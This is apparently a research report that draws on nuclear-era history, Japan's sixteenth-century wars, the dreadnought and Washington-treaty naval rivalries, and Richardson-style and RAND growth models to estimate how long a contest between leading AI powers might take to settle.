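The hydrogen bomb made war far more destructive. A device the United States tested in 1954 was more than a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Holloway argues that the hydrogen bomb also made leaders more careful. Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five such bombs would obliterate several million people in London, and the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would end civilization.

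At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower made a point of describing fallout to the Soviet leaders. Holloway thinks that by then it had become common knowledge among them that nuclear war was unacceptable, meaning that each leader knew this, knew that the others knew it, and knew that the others knew he did.

By 1960, however, both general staffs expected a war to open with an all-out nuclear attack, aimed first at the other side's nuclear forces, and both meant to strike first if they saw an attack coming. Striking first made military sense in the 1950s because bombers on known airfields were easy to destroy. According to Holloway, both sides held back because warning was unreliable and neither believed it could escape retaliation altogether.

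This history fits David Matolcsi's point that leaders had time to learn that nuclear war was unwinnable, but Eisenhower and Khrushchev also drew the false lesson that nuclear threats worked. Eisenhower believed that hints of nuclear attack had ended the Korean War, though Russian archives suggest that Stalin's death mattered more. Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with missiles during the Suez crisis of 1956 and believed that he had made them withdraw. Most historians give much more weight to American financial pressure.

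Common knowledge that war was unacceptable had a perverse effect, because each side could hope that the other would give way first. "I think the people with the strongest nerves will be the winners," Khrushchev said in 1958. That November he gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, and he set another deadline in 1961. Both times the West refused and he let the deadline pass. After those setbacks he sent missiles to Cuba.

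### Near misses

The Soviet Union decided to put missiles in Cuba largely because it had fewer intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles than the United States. In 1962 it had 36 intercontinental missiles and 72 on submarines, while the United States had 203 and 144. Medium-range missiles in Cuba would have narrowed the gap cheaply. Khrushchev misjudged how President Kennedy would react. American officials learned of the missile sites on October 15, Kennedy announced a naval quarantine a week later, and on October 28 Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

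Neither leader wanted war, but they did not control everything their forces did. On October 27 American crews dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior staff officer who happened to be travelling with them, helped calm him. Other veterans dispute how close the captain came to firing.

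On the same day an American U-2 aircraft on an air-sampling flight to the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to bring it home.

An earlier scare happened when there was no crisis. On October 5, 1960, a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a large missile attack on North America. Officers had good reason to doubt the alarm, because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, but an officer who believed it would have had only minutes to get American bombers off the ground.

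### How likely was a nuclear war?

Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought it was about one in a hundred, though both men had attended the same meetings and seen the same intelligence. If Kennedy's lower figure was right, the thirteen-day crisis carried about as much risk of war as twenty years at 2% a year.

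Public US government estimates put the annual risk of nuclear war at 10% at the start of the Cold War, 0.5–2% in the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.1% in the 1980s. Later researchers have tried more explicit methods. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated the risk by multiplying the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis by the chance that such an event does start one, the chance that the crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this grows into full-scale war.

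Others have polled forecasters about present dangers. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the online prediction platform Metaculus recruited a team of forecasters for its *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. They judged the risk for 2022 to be similar to that of an average Cold War year. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction. According to its summary, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The last two rows below spread those figures evenly over about twenty years.

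| Estimate | Method | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Multiplying the steps from a Cuba-like crisis to full-scale war | 0.02–0.5% |
| Metaculus | Forecasters' judgment of full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Open Nuclear Network, experts | Survey, ten million deaths or more | about 0.25% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | Survey, ten million deaths or more | about 0.05% |

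These figures differ in what they measure. Hellman counted only routes to war that resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the last three rows cover the 2020s onward.

The absence of war does little to narrow the range. The total risk from 1949 to 1972 is about 8% at 0.35% a year and about 37% at 2% a year. Peace was therefore likely at either rate, and only about one and a half times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally plausible should now put about 60% on the lower one.

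Treaties did not remove the danger of a false alarm. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a full-scale Soviet attack, and in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported missiles that no one had launched. In the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. That may be true of deliberate war.

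### What brought stability

Submarines did the most to make a first strike pointless. The USS *George Washington* left Charleston on November 15, 1960, with 16 Polaris missiles (Early 2010, *Navy Commemorates 50th Anniversary Of First SSBN Deterrent Patrol*) and spent 66 days underwater (Naval History and Heritage Command, *George Washington III (SSBN-598)*). An attacker could destroy every bomber base and missile silo in the United States and still lose 16 cities to a vessel it couldn't find. An American president who received a doubtful warning could also wait without losing the ability to retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter had warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that owning bombs does not automatically deter an enemy, and that safety in the 1960s would take sustained effort and hard choices.

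Yet the worst crisis came two years after that first patrol. The United States was by then fairly safe from a disarming strike and the Soviet Union was not, which helps to explain why Khrushchev gambled on putting missiles in Cuba. The rivalry became stable once both sides could survive a first strike and retaliate. For the several years when only one could, the weaker power had a strong motive to take a risky shortcut to catch up.

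Satellites ended much of the guesswork about Soviet forces. Soviet secrecy and boasting had produced two false alarms in Washington, over a "bomber gap" in 1955 and a "missile gap" after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead in missiles. This knowledge may have added to the danger in the short run, because during the Berlin crisis that year Kennedy's government looked into a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces.

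In the longer run satellites made treaties possible, because each side could use them to check the other's weapons without permission. In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) had told the Secretary of Defense that any disarmament deal with Moscow was likely to harm American security, and Soviet leaders would not admit the inspectors who might have reassured the Chiefs. In 1972 each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Satellite photographs could be used to count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, so SALT I limited launchers rather than warheads. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile.

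The shock of the 1962 Cuban crisis also sped up arms control. There had been no significant agreement before it, but within ten months the two governments had agreed on the hotline and the test ban. As a sign of how the crisis had sobered Moscow, *Arms Control* quotes the Khrushchev government's 1963 rebuke to the Chinese communists: "The atomic bomb does not respect the class principle". But fear alone did not produce limits on missiles, which took another nine years, during which the Soviet Union caught up and satellites improved.

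### What kept it unsettled

New weapons repeatedly changed what each side had to fear. The hydrogen bomb came seven years after the first atomic test, and long-range missiles a few years after that. Between 1950 and 1962, by Holloway's figures, the American stockpile grew from 369 weapons to over 27,000, and the Soviet one from a handful to about 3,300. The American stockpile did not peak until 1967, when it reached 31,255, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an early attempt to put atomic energy under international control, had failed, and by 1964 Britain, France and China had all built their own bombs.

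Trachtenberg puts more weight on a political dispute. He argues that each superpower was content to leave the other's half of Europe alone, except that the Soviet Union could not accept a West Germany that was too strong and independent. As late as 1963, the Soviet foreign minister called Germany "problem number one". Trachtenberg's book on the European settlement ends that year, which would make the period 14 years long, counting from the Soviet test. If he is right, an earlier deal over Germany would have shortened the contest more than faster progress on submarines and satellites.

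The settlement was not permanent either. Neither government fully accepted that it had to live with the other's ability to destroy it, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that current American plans for new weapons and missile defenses are consistent with trying to win at every level of a nuclear conflict. It adds that no president who faced nuclear war thought winning this way was achievable or safe.

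### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Nuclear weapons spread slowly because the materials were hard to make. Soviet spies had obtained important details of the American program during the war, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium mines and reactors. Two months after its first test, it had only just produced enough plutonium for a second bomb. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file, so a thief who copies it has the finished product. Running it at scale takes many chips, whose role is somewhat like uranium's, but a rival may already own them.

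The nuclear balance was also able to settle because the main facts behind it stopped changing. Submarines were hard to find in 1960, and their successors were still hard to find in 1990. A warhead could deter without being more advanced than the other side's. AI powers might reach a balance based on one generation of systems and lose it when the next arrives, whether or not AI also undermines nuclear deterrence.

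Governments owned every nuclear weapon. Truman kept the American stockpile in civilian rather than military custody in peacetime, and Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the Cuban crisis by letter because each could withdraw his own side's weapons. Companies, by contrast, hold much of the most advanced AI and the knowledge of what it can do. Gordin points out that AGI forecasters face corporate secrecy where their predecessors faced military secrecy, and that they also lack an agreed description of AGI. The Americans learned from a radioactive cloud in 1949 that their monopoly was over, but an AI company that caught up with the leader would leave no such trace.

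Speed may be the largest difference. At the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the changes between the Soviet test and SALT I would fit into a little over two years, less than the two and a half years it took to negotiate SALT I.

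## Firearms in Japan and the battleship race

The nuclear rivalry settled with both superpowers intact. Japan's sixteenth-century civil wars ended in conquest, with one family ruling the whole country and disarming its rivals. In the naval race before 1914, Germany fell too far behind Britain to win, but the two countries still went to war.

### How Japan's wars ended

In 1543 Portuguese traders landed on the Japanese island of Tanegashima and showed its lord a matchlock gun. Japan had an emperor and a shogun, or military ruler, but regional lords called daimyo held the real power and had been fighting one another since 1467. Japanese smiths soon copied the gun, so no daimyo could keep it to himself. Other kinds of guns had probably reached Japan earlier, according to *Oda Nobunaga, Guns, and Early Modern Warfare in Japan* (Varley, 2007). A priest's diary records that a visiting official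 startled people in Kyoto by firing a gun in 1466.

Oda Nobunaga, a daimyo from central Japan, marched into Kyoto in 1568 and deposed the shogun five years later. In 1575 he and his ally Tokugawa Ieyasu used massed guns to defeat the Takeda family at Nagashino. One of Nobunaga's generals turned on him in 1582, and another, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, finished conquering the country in 1590. Hideyoshi died in 1598 and his followers split. Ieyasu beat one faction at Sekigahara in 1600, became shogun, and destroyed Hideyoshi's heir at Osaka Castle in 1615.

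The contest therefore lasted 47 years from the arrival of Portuguese guns if it ended with Hideyoshi's conquest, or 72 if it ended at Osaka. Twice, the death of a ruler who had won or seemed close to winning reopened it. Forethought argues that a regime could store its values in AI, in which case a future winner's death might not reopen the contest.

The contest was also brutal. In 1571 Nobunaga's troops killed the monks of the Enryakuji temple complex, along with villagers sheltering there. In 1574 his troops reportedly killed as many as 20,000 people when they destroyed a group of forts that a Buddhist sect held at Nagashima.

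The winners then took away the means of starting another war. Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their swords and guns in 1588. The Tokugawa government limited most daimyo to one castle each in 1615 and later made them leave their families in the capital as hostages. Its rule lasted 264 years, according to The Japan Times' *volleys that rang the death knell of an age* (2003), and after a rebellion in 1637–38 the country had no major war for over two centuries.

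After peace came at home, Hideyoshi sent his newly united armies to invade Korea in 1592. The long peace that followed also depended on Japan's distance from foreign powers, none of which seriously tried to force it open until American warships arrived in 1853. An AI power that dominated one region would have much closer rivals.

### How much credit the guns deserve

Varley traces the popular account of Nobunaga's victory at Nagashino to a seventeenth-century bestseller that embellished an earlier chronicle by one of Nobunaga's own soldiers. In the popular account, Nobunaga won through tactical genius. He placed 3,000 gunners behind wooden fences in three ranks that fired in turn, and they shot down the Takeda cavalry as it charged. The Japanese army's general staff made this version official history in 1910.

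According to the original chronicle, Nobunaga's side had 1,000 guns, and their fire cut down most of the attackers. The chronicle does not mention ranks firing in turn. But the Takeda had guns too, though fewer, and most of their men probably fought on foot. Their commander also chose to attack a fortified army more than twice the size of his own.

Historians disagree about how much guns changed Japanese warfare overall. Suzuki Masaya, whose figures Varley reports, argues that they continued an old trend toward fighting at a distance. Arrows, stones and other missiles already caused 75% of recorded wounds between 1501 and 1560, before armies used guns regularly. Varley finds this view too narrow, because guns also gave commanders a reason to drill and organize their men. He concludes that guns definitely altered the course of warfare, and that whether to call this a revolution or an evolution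 is a matter of definition.

Stephen Morillo, a historian of Europe, reverses the usual order of cause and effect by arguing that strong government came first. In his account, some daimyo already ran their territories well enough to pay for guns and large armies of foot soldiers. *Guns and the Struggle for Power*, a Japanese government history from MLIT, agrees that foot soldiers were displacing mounted samurai when the guns arrived, but it credits daimyo who adopted firearms with an advantage over those who didn't.

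Nearly every major daimyo could get some guns, so having them cannot by itself explain why Nobunaga and his successors won. They could also buy more guns, keep armies in the field all year and persuade enemies to change sides. Nobunaga took one fortress in 1573 by winning over two of its three commanders, and a daimyo who switched sides during the battle of Sekigahara did much to decide the outcome. If Morillo is right, rapid diffusion does not guarantee a balance of power, because a technology that everyone has may be worth most to whoever can pay for and organize it on the largest scale.

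Whether guns shortened the wars is harder to judge. The daimyo had fought for 76 years before the Portuguese arrived and fought for up to 72 more afterwards, and no one can say how long the wars would have continued without guns.

### Why Britain made its own fleet obsolete

Germany set out in 1898 to build a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, expected it to deter Britain and pressure the British into treating Germany as an equal empire, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Britain had the world's largest navy and a long lead. In December 1906, it commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which had steam turbines and ten 12-inch guns, while older battleships usually had four.

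The new ship made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. In 1906 the reference book *Jane's Fighting Ships* still ranked Germany only fifth among naval powers, as Kelley Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*, notes. By the end of 1909, adding up the yearly figures in History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914*, Britain had eight battleships of the new type and Germany had seven. (These figures leave out battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armored, and in which Britain was further ahead.)

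A leader can have good reason to do this. Other navies were already planning ships armed only with big guns, according to another 1914-1918-online entry, so Britain's old lead would probably have lost its value whatever Britain did. Britain could also build faster. *Dreadnought* took 14 months, while the first American ships of the type took more than three years.

Suppose a leader is 20 ships ahead in the old type. If it introduces the new type itself, it expects to be 8 ahead in that type. If a rival does so first, it expects to be 4 behind. Let p be the chance that a rival will move first if the leader waits. Waiting is then worth 20(1 − p) − 4p on average, so moving first is better when

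8 > 20 − 24p

This holds when p is above 50%. With faster shipyards, the leader might expect to be 14 ahead after moving first, and the threshold falls to 25%. The numbers are invented, but an AI power could face the same choice over a training method that needs far fewer chips. Using the method would reduce the value of its own chips and show rivals that such a method exists. If the power waited, a rival might find the method first.

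The men who ordered *Dreadnought* may not have reasoned this way. Angus Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, argues that Admiral John Fisher, the ship's creator, was trying to save money and wanted to replace battleships with submarines and fast armored cruisers. The 1905–06 budget contained one battleship and four such cruisers. Ross argues that Britain drifted into a battleship race because its navy preferred the kind of ship it already understood. Arthur Marder's older, standard account holds that Fisher designed his reforms with Germany in mind.

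### How the race eased and war came anyway

Germany answered with laws that provided for three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908. Germans began to fear a sudden British attack, and the British began to suspect that Germany was building faster than it admitted. In 1909 Britain started a huge construction program and raised taxes to pay for it.

Germany could not keep up because its government found it hard to raise new taxes and critics wanted the money for the army. By 1914 Britain had 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58% of the British total, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had wanted. According to 1914-1918-online, the race had been decided almost as soon as it began, though German naval leaders struggled to admit it.

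The race eased without an agreement. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks, but neither side would accept a deal that left it worse off, and Tirpitz was able to block any compromise. Counting from *Dreadnought*, the race lasted about six years before it eased. Those years included more than one round of technical change, since newer ships had already outclassed *Dreadnought*.

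Germany did not become less dangerous after losing the naval race. According to the 1914-1918-online account, the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but its outcome fed German leaders' panic about losing their place as a world power. That panic made them more willing to gamble that July. Memories of the naval challenge also influenced Britain's decision to fight when Germany invaded Belgium and France.

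The more urgent shift in power was on land. *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (Chan 2021) cites research that treats 1914 as a preventive war, in which Germany attacked Russia before Russia could grow too strong. Alliances then spread a dispute over Serbia across Europe. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap* (Wan 2026) calls the behavior of alliances a closer cause of such wars than shifts in power. Either way, a stable balance at sea could not end the settling period while armies and alliances still gave governments a reason to fight. AI powers might likewise reach a stalemate in cyberattacks and still fear one another's drones.

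### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began a new battleship race. They stopped it with a treaty they signed with France and Italy in Washington in February 1922. The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy at 1.75 each on the same scale. The signatories scrapped many ships, built almost no new ones for ten years and limited future ones to 35,000 tons each and 16-inch guns.

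Naval limits succeeded in 1922, after failing in 1912, partly because Britain was in debt and the US Congress did not want to pay for a larger fleet, although the United States could afford to outbuild everyone. Japan had demanded 70% of the American total, but American codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's instructions to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60%. Japan accepted after the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without bases there, a larger American fleet would have had great trouble attacking Japan.

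The treaty worked without inspectors because battleships were easy to see and count, unlike the work inside a data centre. Each took years to build in one of a few large shipyards, naval attachés kept track of them, and reference books listed them. The ships' weight was harder to check, and several cruisers and battleships that governments declared to be within the limits were thousands of tons over.

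The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so competition moved to cruisers, which navies built right up to the cap. A conference at Geneva in 1927 broke up after six weeks because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser limits. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

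The rules for aircraft carriers had a larger effect. They limited total tonnage but let navies convert some of the unfinished capital ships that they would otherwise have had to scrap, so the 1922 limits on battleships helped to produce the carriers that later replaced them. Japan turned two of its unfinished ships into the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

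The system ended because Japan no longer wanted it. Opponents of the treaty gained control of the Japanese navy in the early 1930s, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936, but the limits on total tonnage lapsed at the end of that year. Japan then began building a battleship of well over 60,000 tons and kept its size secret.

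The Washington limits lasted nearly 15 years, and no signatory fought another in that time, although Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. The treaty deserves some credit for the peace, but none of these governments was eager for war in the 1920s. Five years after the limits lapsed, Japan and the United States were fighting. Like the agreement in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the treaty gained time, but the governments did not use that time to settle who would dominate East Asia.

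### Allison's sixteen cases

A larger set of cases might give a firmer answer. The best-known set comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who looked for every contest since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He calls the danger of war in such contests Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growth. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen contests, twelve of which ended in war.

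The list seems to imply a 75% chance of war. Critics object first to the choice of cases. Chan (2019), in *Thucydides' Trap*, points out that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but omits Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. It also omits the Crimean War and the Spanish-American War. But the list leaves out peaceful cases too, which makes war look too likely. Japan's economy overtook those of Britain and France without war, and China's later overtook all three. Adding ten peaceful cases would lower the rate from 75% to 46%.

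Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* replies that the project tried to include every case, so there is no sample to be biased. That defense needs a clear test for what counts as a case, but the project relies on the judgment of leading histories and admits that no agreed measure of national power exists. Graduate students and faculty at New York University who re-examined the project found that it never formally defines "rising" and "ruling" and relies heavily on one reference work to settle disagreements. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, adds that the list leaves out other variables that might explain the wars.

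Sixteen cases would be a small sample even if the list were perfect. If they were independent draws from one stable process, twelve wars would be compatible with a true rate of war anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The project also counts any conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year as a war. Both sides survived most of its wars, so the 75% rate of war is not the chance of catastrophe as this report defines it.

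For estimating the settling period, the more serious gap is that the 75% figure doesn't account for how long each rivalry lasted. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 75% chance of war is about 7% a year, but over 100 years it is only about 1.4% a year. Allison's list includes both short and long rivalries. The Anglo-Dutch wars ran from 1652 to 1674, while the Ottomans and Habsburgs fought on and off from 1526 to 1699.

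One of the peaceful cases, between Spain and Portugal, ended very quickly. Columbus's voyage of 1492 suddenly changed the balance between them, and rumors spread that Portugal was preparing a fleet to seize his discoveries. Both kingdoms remembered an expensive stalemate in the 1470s, and neither could easily afford another war. Pope Alexander VI proposed a line dividing the new lands between them. Portugal rejected it, but in 1494 both kingdoms accepted a line farther west. The Belfer Center gives most weight to the pope's power to excommunicate a king, which both crowns feared more than losing territory. AI powers have no arbiter they fear as much.

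| Contest | Dates | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal | 1492–1494 | 2 | Treaty, with the pope as arbiter |
| Dreadnought race | 1906–1912 | 6 | Germany fell too far behind |
| Japan after Portuguese guns | 1543–1590 or 1615 | 47 or 72 | Conquest |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because historians remember the cases for their dramatic endings and the dates depend on what counts as an ending. But a single case can disprove a sweeping claim. Japan shows that rivals who all have the same weapon can still end up under one ruler, and Spain and Portugal show that a sudden shift in power can lead to a quick and lasting deal.

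People living through such a contest may also be unable to tell whether it is over. In 1591, the battle of Sekigahara and the siege of Osaka were still to come, but Hideyoshi controlled Japan, and an observer there would have had good reason to think the wars had ended the year before.

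## Arms-race and growth models of whether a lead grows or fades

Mathematical models show which forces widen one AI power's lead, which forces shrink it, and how long the outcome might take. They can't predict whether the lead would last, because nobody knows the right numbers to put in.

### Richardson's arms race

The classic model is the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who drove an ambulance in the First World War and later studied the arms race that came before it. Let x be one country's arms and y its rival's. Richardson assumed that they change as follows:

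dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the expense of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbor. A negative g or h means goodwill.

The race settles only if ab > kl, meaning that expense restrains arming more than fear drives it. The first country's arms then level off at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), which rises without limit as kl approaches ab.

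Suppose the two countries are alike, so that a = b and k = l. Adding the equations shows that their combined arms approach the final level with a time constant of 1/(a − k), the time it takes the remaining distance to shrink to 37% of its initial size. With a = 0.5 a year, the time constant is 10 years if k = 0.4 and 3.3 years if k = 0.2. Closing 95% of the distance takes three time constants, or about 30 and 10 years respectively. If k = 0.6, combined arms never level off and eventually double about every seven years.

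If the two countries have equal grievances, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference between them shrinks with a time constant of 1/(a + k), which is only 1.1 years when k = 0.4. Fear makes each side match the other, so in this model a lead shrinks even when total spending grows without limit. Richardson's equations leave out spending limits such as the one that held Germany back before 1914.

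AI could make the race settle faster or stop it from settling. If every rate rose tenfold, the 10-year time constant would fall to one year. But automated factories might let countries react faster while legislatures and voters restrain spending no faster than before. If the reaction rate k rose from 0.4 to 0.8 while the restraint rate a stayed at 0.5, the race would no longer settle, and arms would double every 2.3 years.

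A treaty can reverse an arms race if the two countries feel goodwill toward each other. When k = 0.6, a = 0.5 and g = h = −1, they will keep building if each has more than 10 units of arms and disarm if each has fewer. A treaty that cut both from 12 to 8 would therefore reverse the race. If g and h were +1 instead, the same cut would only delay it.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations do not model war, so two countries could settle at stable levels of arms and still have good reason to attack. They also count a weapon bought ten years ago as equal to one bought today, which makes them a poor guide to rivals whose best systems go out of date within months.

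### RAND's model of a lead

A newer model, from the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), divides the world into a leading bloc and a following one and tracks the lead as three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, is how much more capable the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more of the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, covers chips, data centres and the electricity to run them.

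The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means parity, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. If a log gap doubles twice, a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold.

The leader starts with a temporary head start. Once that has faded, and if there are plenty of chips, two equations decide what happens:

dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔz

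dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz

The terms λx and λz describe how each gap would change without the other's influence. A negative value means the gap fades, because followers copy the technology or the leader runs out of new places to use it. The other two terms link the gaps. β measures how much using AI widely improves it, through the data and experience that use produces. ρ measures how much improving AI increases its use, since better AI is worth using more widely.

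If λx and λz are both negative, the lead still runs away when

βρ > λxλz

This condition has the same form as Richardson's. In his model, an arms race grows without limit when the two countries' fear of each other outweighs the expense of arming, and here the lead grows without limit when learning and deployment outweigh copying. With λx = −0.3 and λz = −0.2, this happens when βρ exceeds 0.06.

| β and ρ | βρ | What the log gap eventually does |
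|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Halves every 5 years |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | Halves every 16 years |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | Doubles every 13 years |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Doubles every 2.7 years |

Without any feedback, the technology gap would halve every 2.3 years and the deployment gap every 3.5. Feedback too weak to make a lead run away can still make it last several times longer, as in the second row. Even a lead that runs away may take a long time to matter. In the third row, the advantage takes about 35 years to grow from twofold to a hundredfold, but in the last row it takes less than eight. The contest lasts longest close to the threshold, where the lead fades or grows only slowly.

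A shortage of chips changes the equations, because a bloc can't use more AI than its hardware will run. This looks like a brake on the leader. But the leader is also richer and can spend its extra income on hardware, and a term μ measures how strongly a gap in income feeds the gap in hardware. Writing λh for the rate at which a hardware lead fades, the leader pulls away if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

If λx = −0.1, λh = −0.15 and μ = 0.05, the lead keeps growing when β is above 0.2. Without reinvestment, it would fade for any value of β. Sytsma lets μ range from 0.003, close to recent spending on cloud computing as a share of the world economy, to 0.1, a wartime effort of about 10% of output a year.

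Slow investment delays the income gap but can't close it if technology and deployment are already pulling apart.

The model also allows λx to be positive, which means that better AI speeds up AI research so much that a technology lead grows without limit, even if the leader hardly uses its AI for anything else. Sytsma concedes that in the real world followers may try harder the further behind they fall, in which case some of these leads would level off at a very large but finite gap.

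### Results of 4,000 simulated races

Since nobody can measure most of these terms, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 races of 20 years each. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded quickly or slowly. By his main test, a leader is dominant if its income reaches at least 100 times the follower's within the 20 years and its lead is still growing. At that point, a leader putting 10% of its output into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year.

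| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the races, and the length of the head start barely changed that share. In the rest, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold. The leader in those races was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, a modest advantage that is hard to call decisive.

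Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 races that reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware produced 80 of the rest, and the loop between learning and deployment produced the other two. According to Sytsma's newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, races with self-reinforcing progress took a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, and the fastest took three. Races without it took a median of about 14.5 years. These figures exclude races that took longer than 20 years or never reached the gap.

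The shares in the table depend heavily on how Sytsma chose λx. Values were drawn evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which made AI progress self-reinforcing from the start in about five-eighths of the races, or 2,500 of them. Roughly 78% of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If self-reinforcing progress had only a 30% chance and the other assumptions stayed the same, about 27% of races would be expected to end in a hundredfold gap. At a 10% chance, the figure would be 13%.

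The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, and automating AI research might make that progress four times as fast. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress counts toward the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up despite copying by rivals. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.53. If the leader kept only an eighth, the limit would be about half as high.

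### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested two policies that the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented.

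| AI progress | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | Denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-reinforcing | Containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Not self-reinforcing | Denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Not self-reinforcing | Containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent dominance, it delayed dominance by an average of 1.3 years if AI progress was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it wasn't. Starting earlier helped. In self-reinforcing races, strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps when it began while the gap was still small, roughly twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap.

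Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but this fits races where progress was self-reinforcing better than races where it wasn't. In the latter, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap, strengthening the policy tripled its success rate.

The tested measures did poorly against self-reinforcing progress partly because they were so small. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, which hardly matters if λx starts at 0.3. An agreement that stopped the leader from using AI to speed up AI research would lower λx much more, but Sytsma didn't test one.

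The model leaves out alliances and war. To carry out denial, a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would have to disrupt the leader's industry, and the leader might well treat this as an attack. A follower that saw denial failing might consider using force to stop the leader's rise. A hundredfold income gap also does not amount to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, and Sytsma does not claim that the richer bloc could coerce the other.

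### Could one bloc outgrow the rest?

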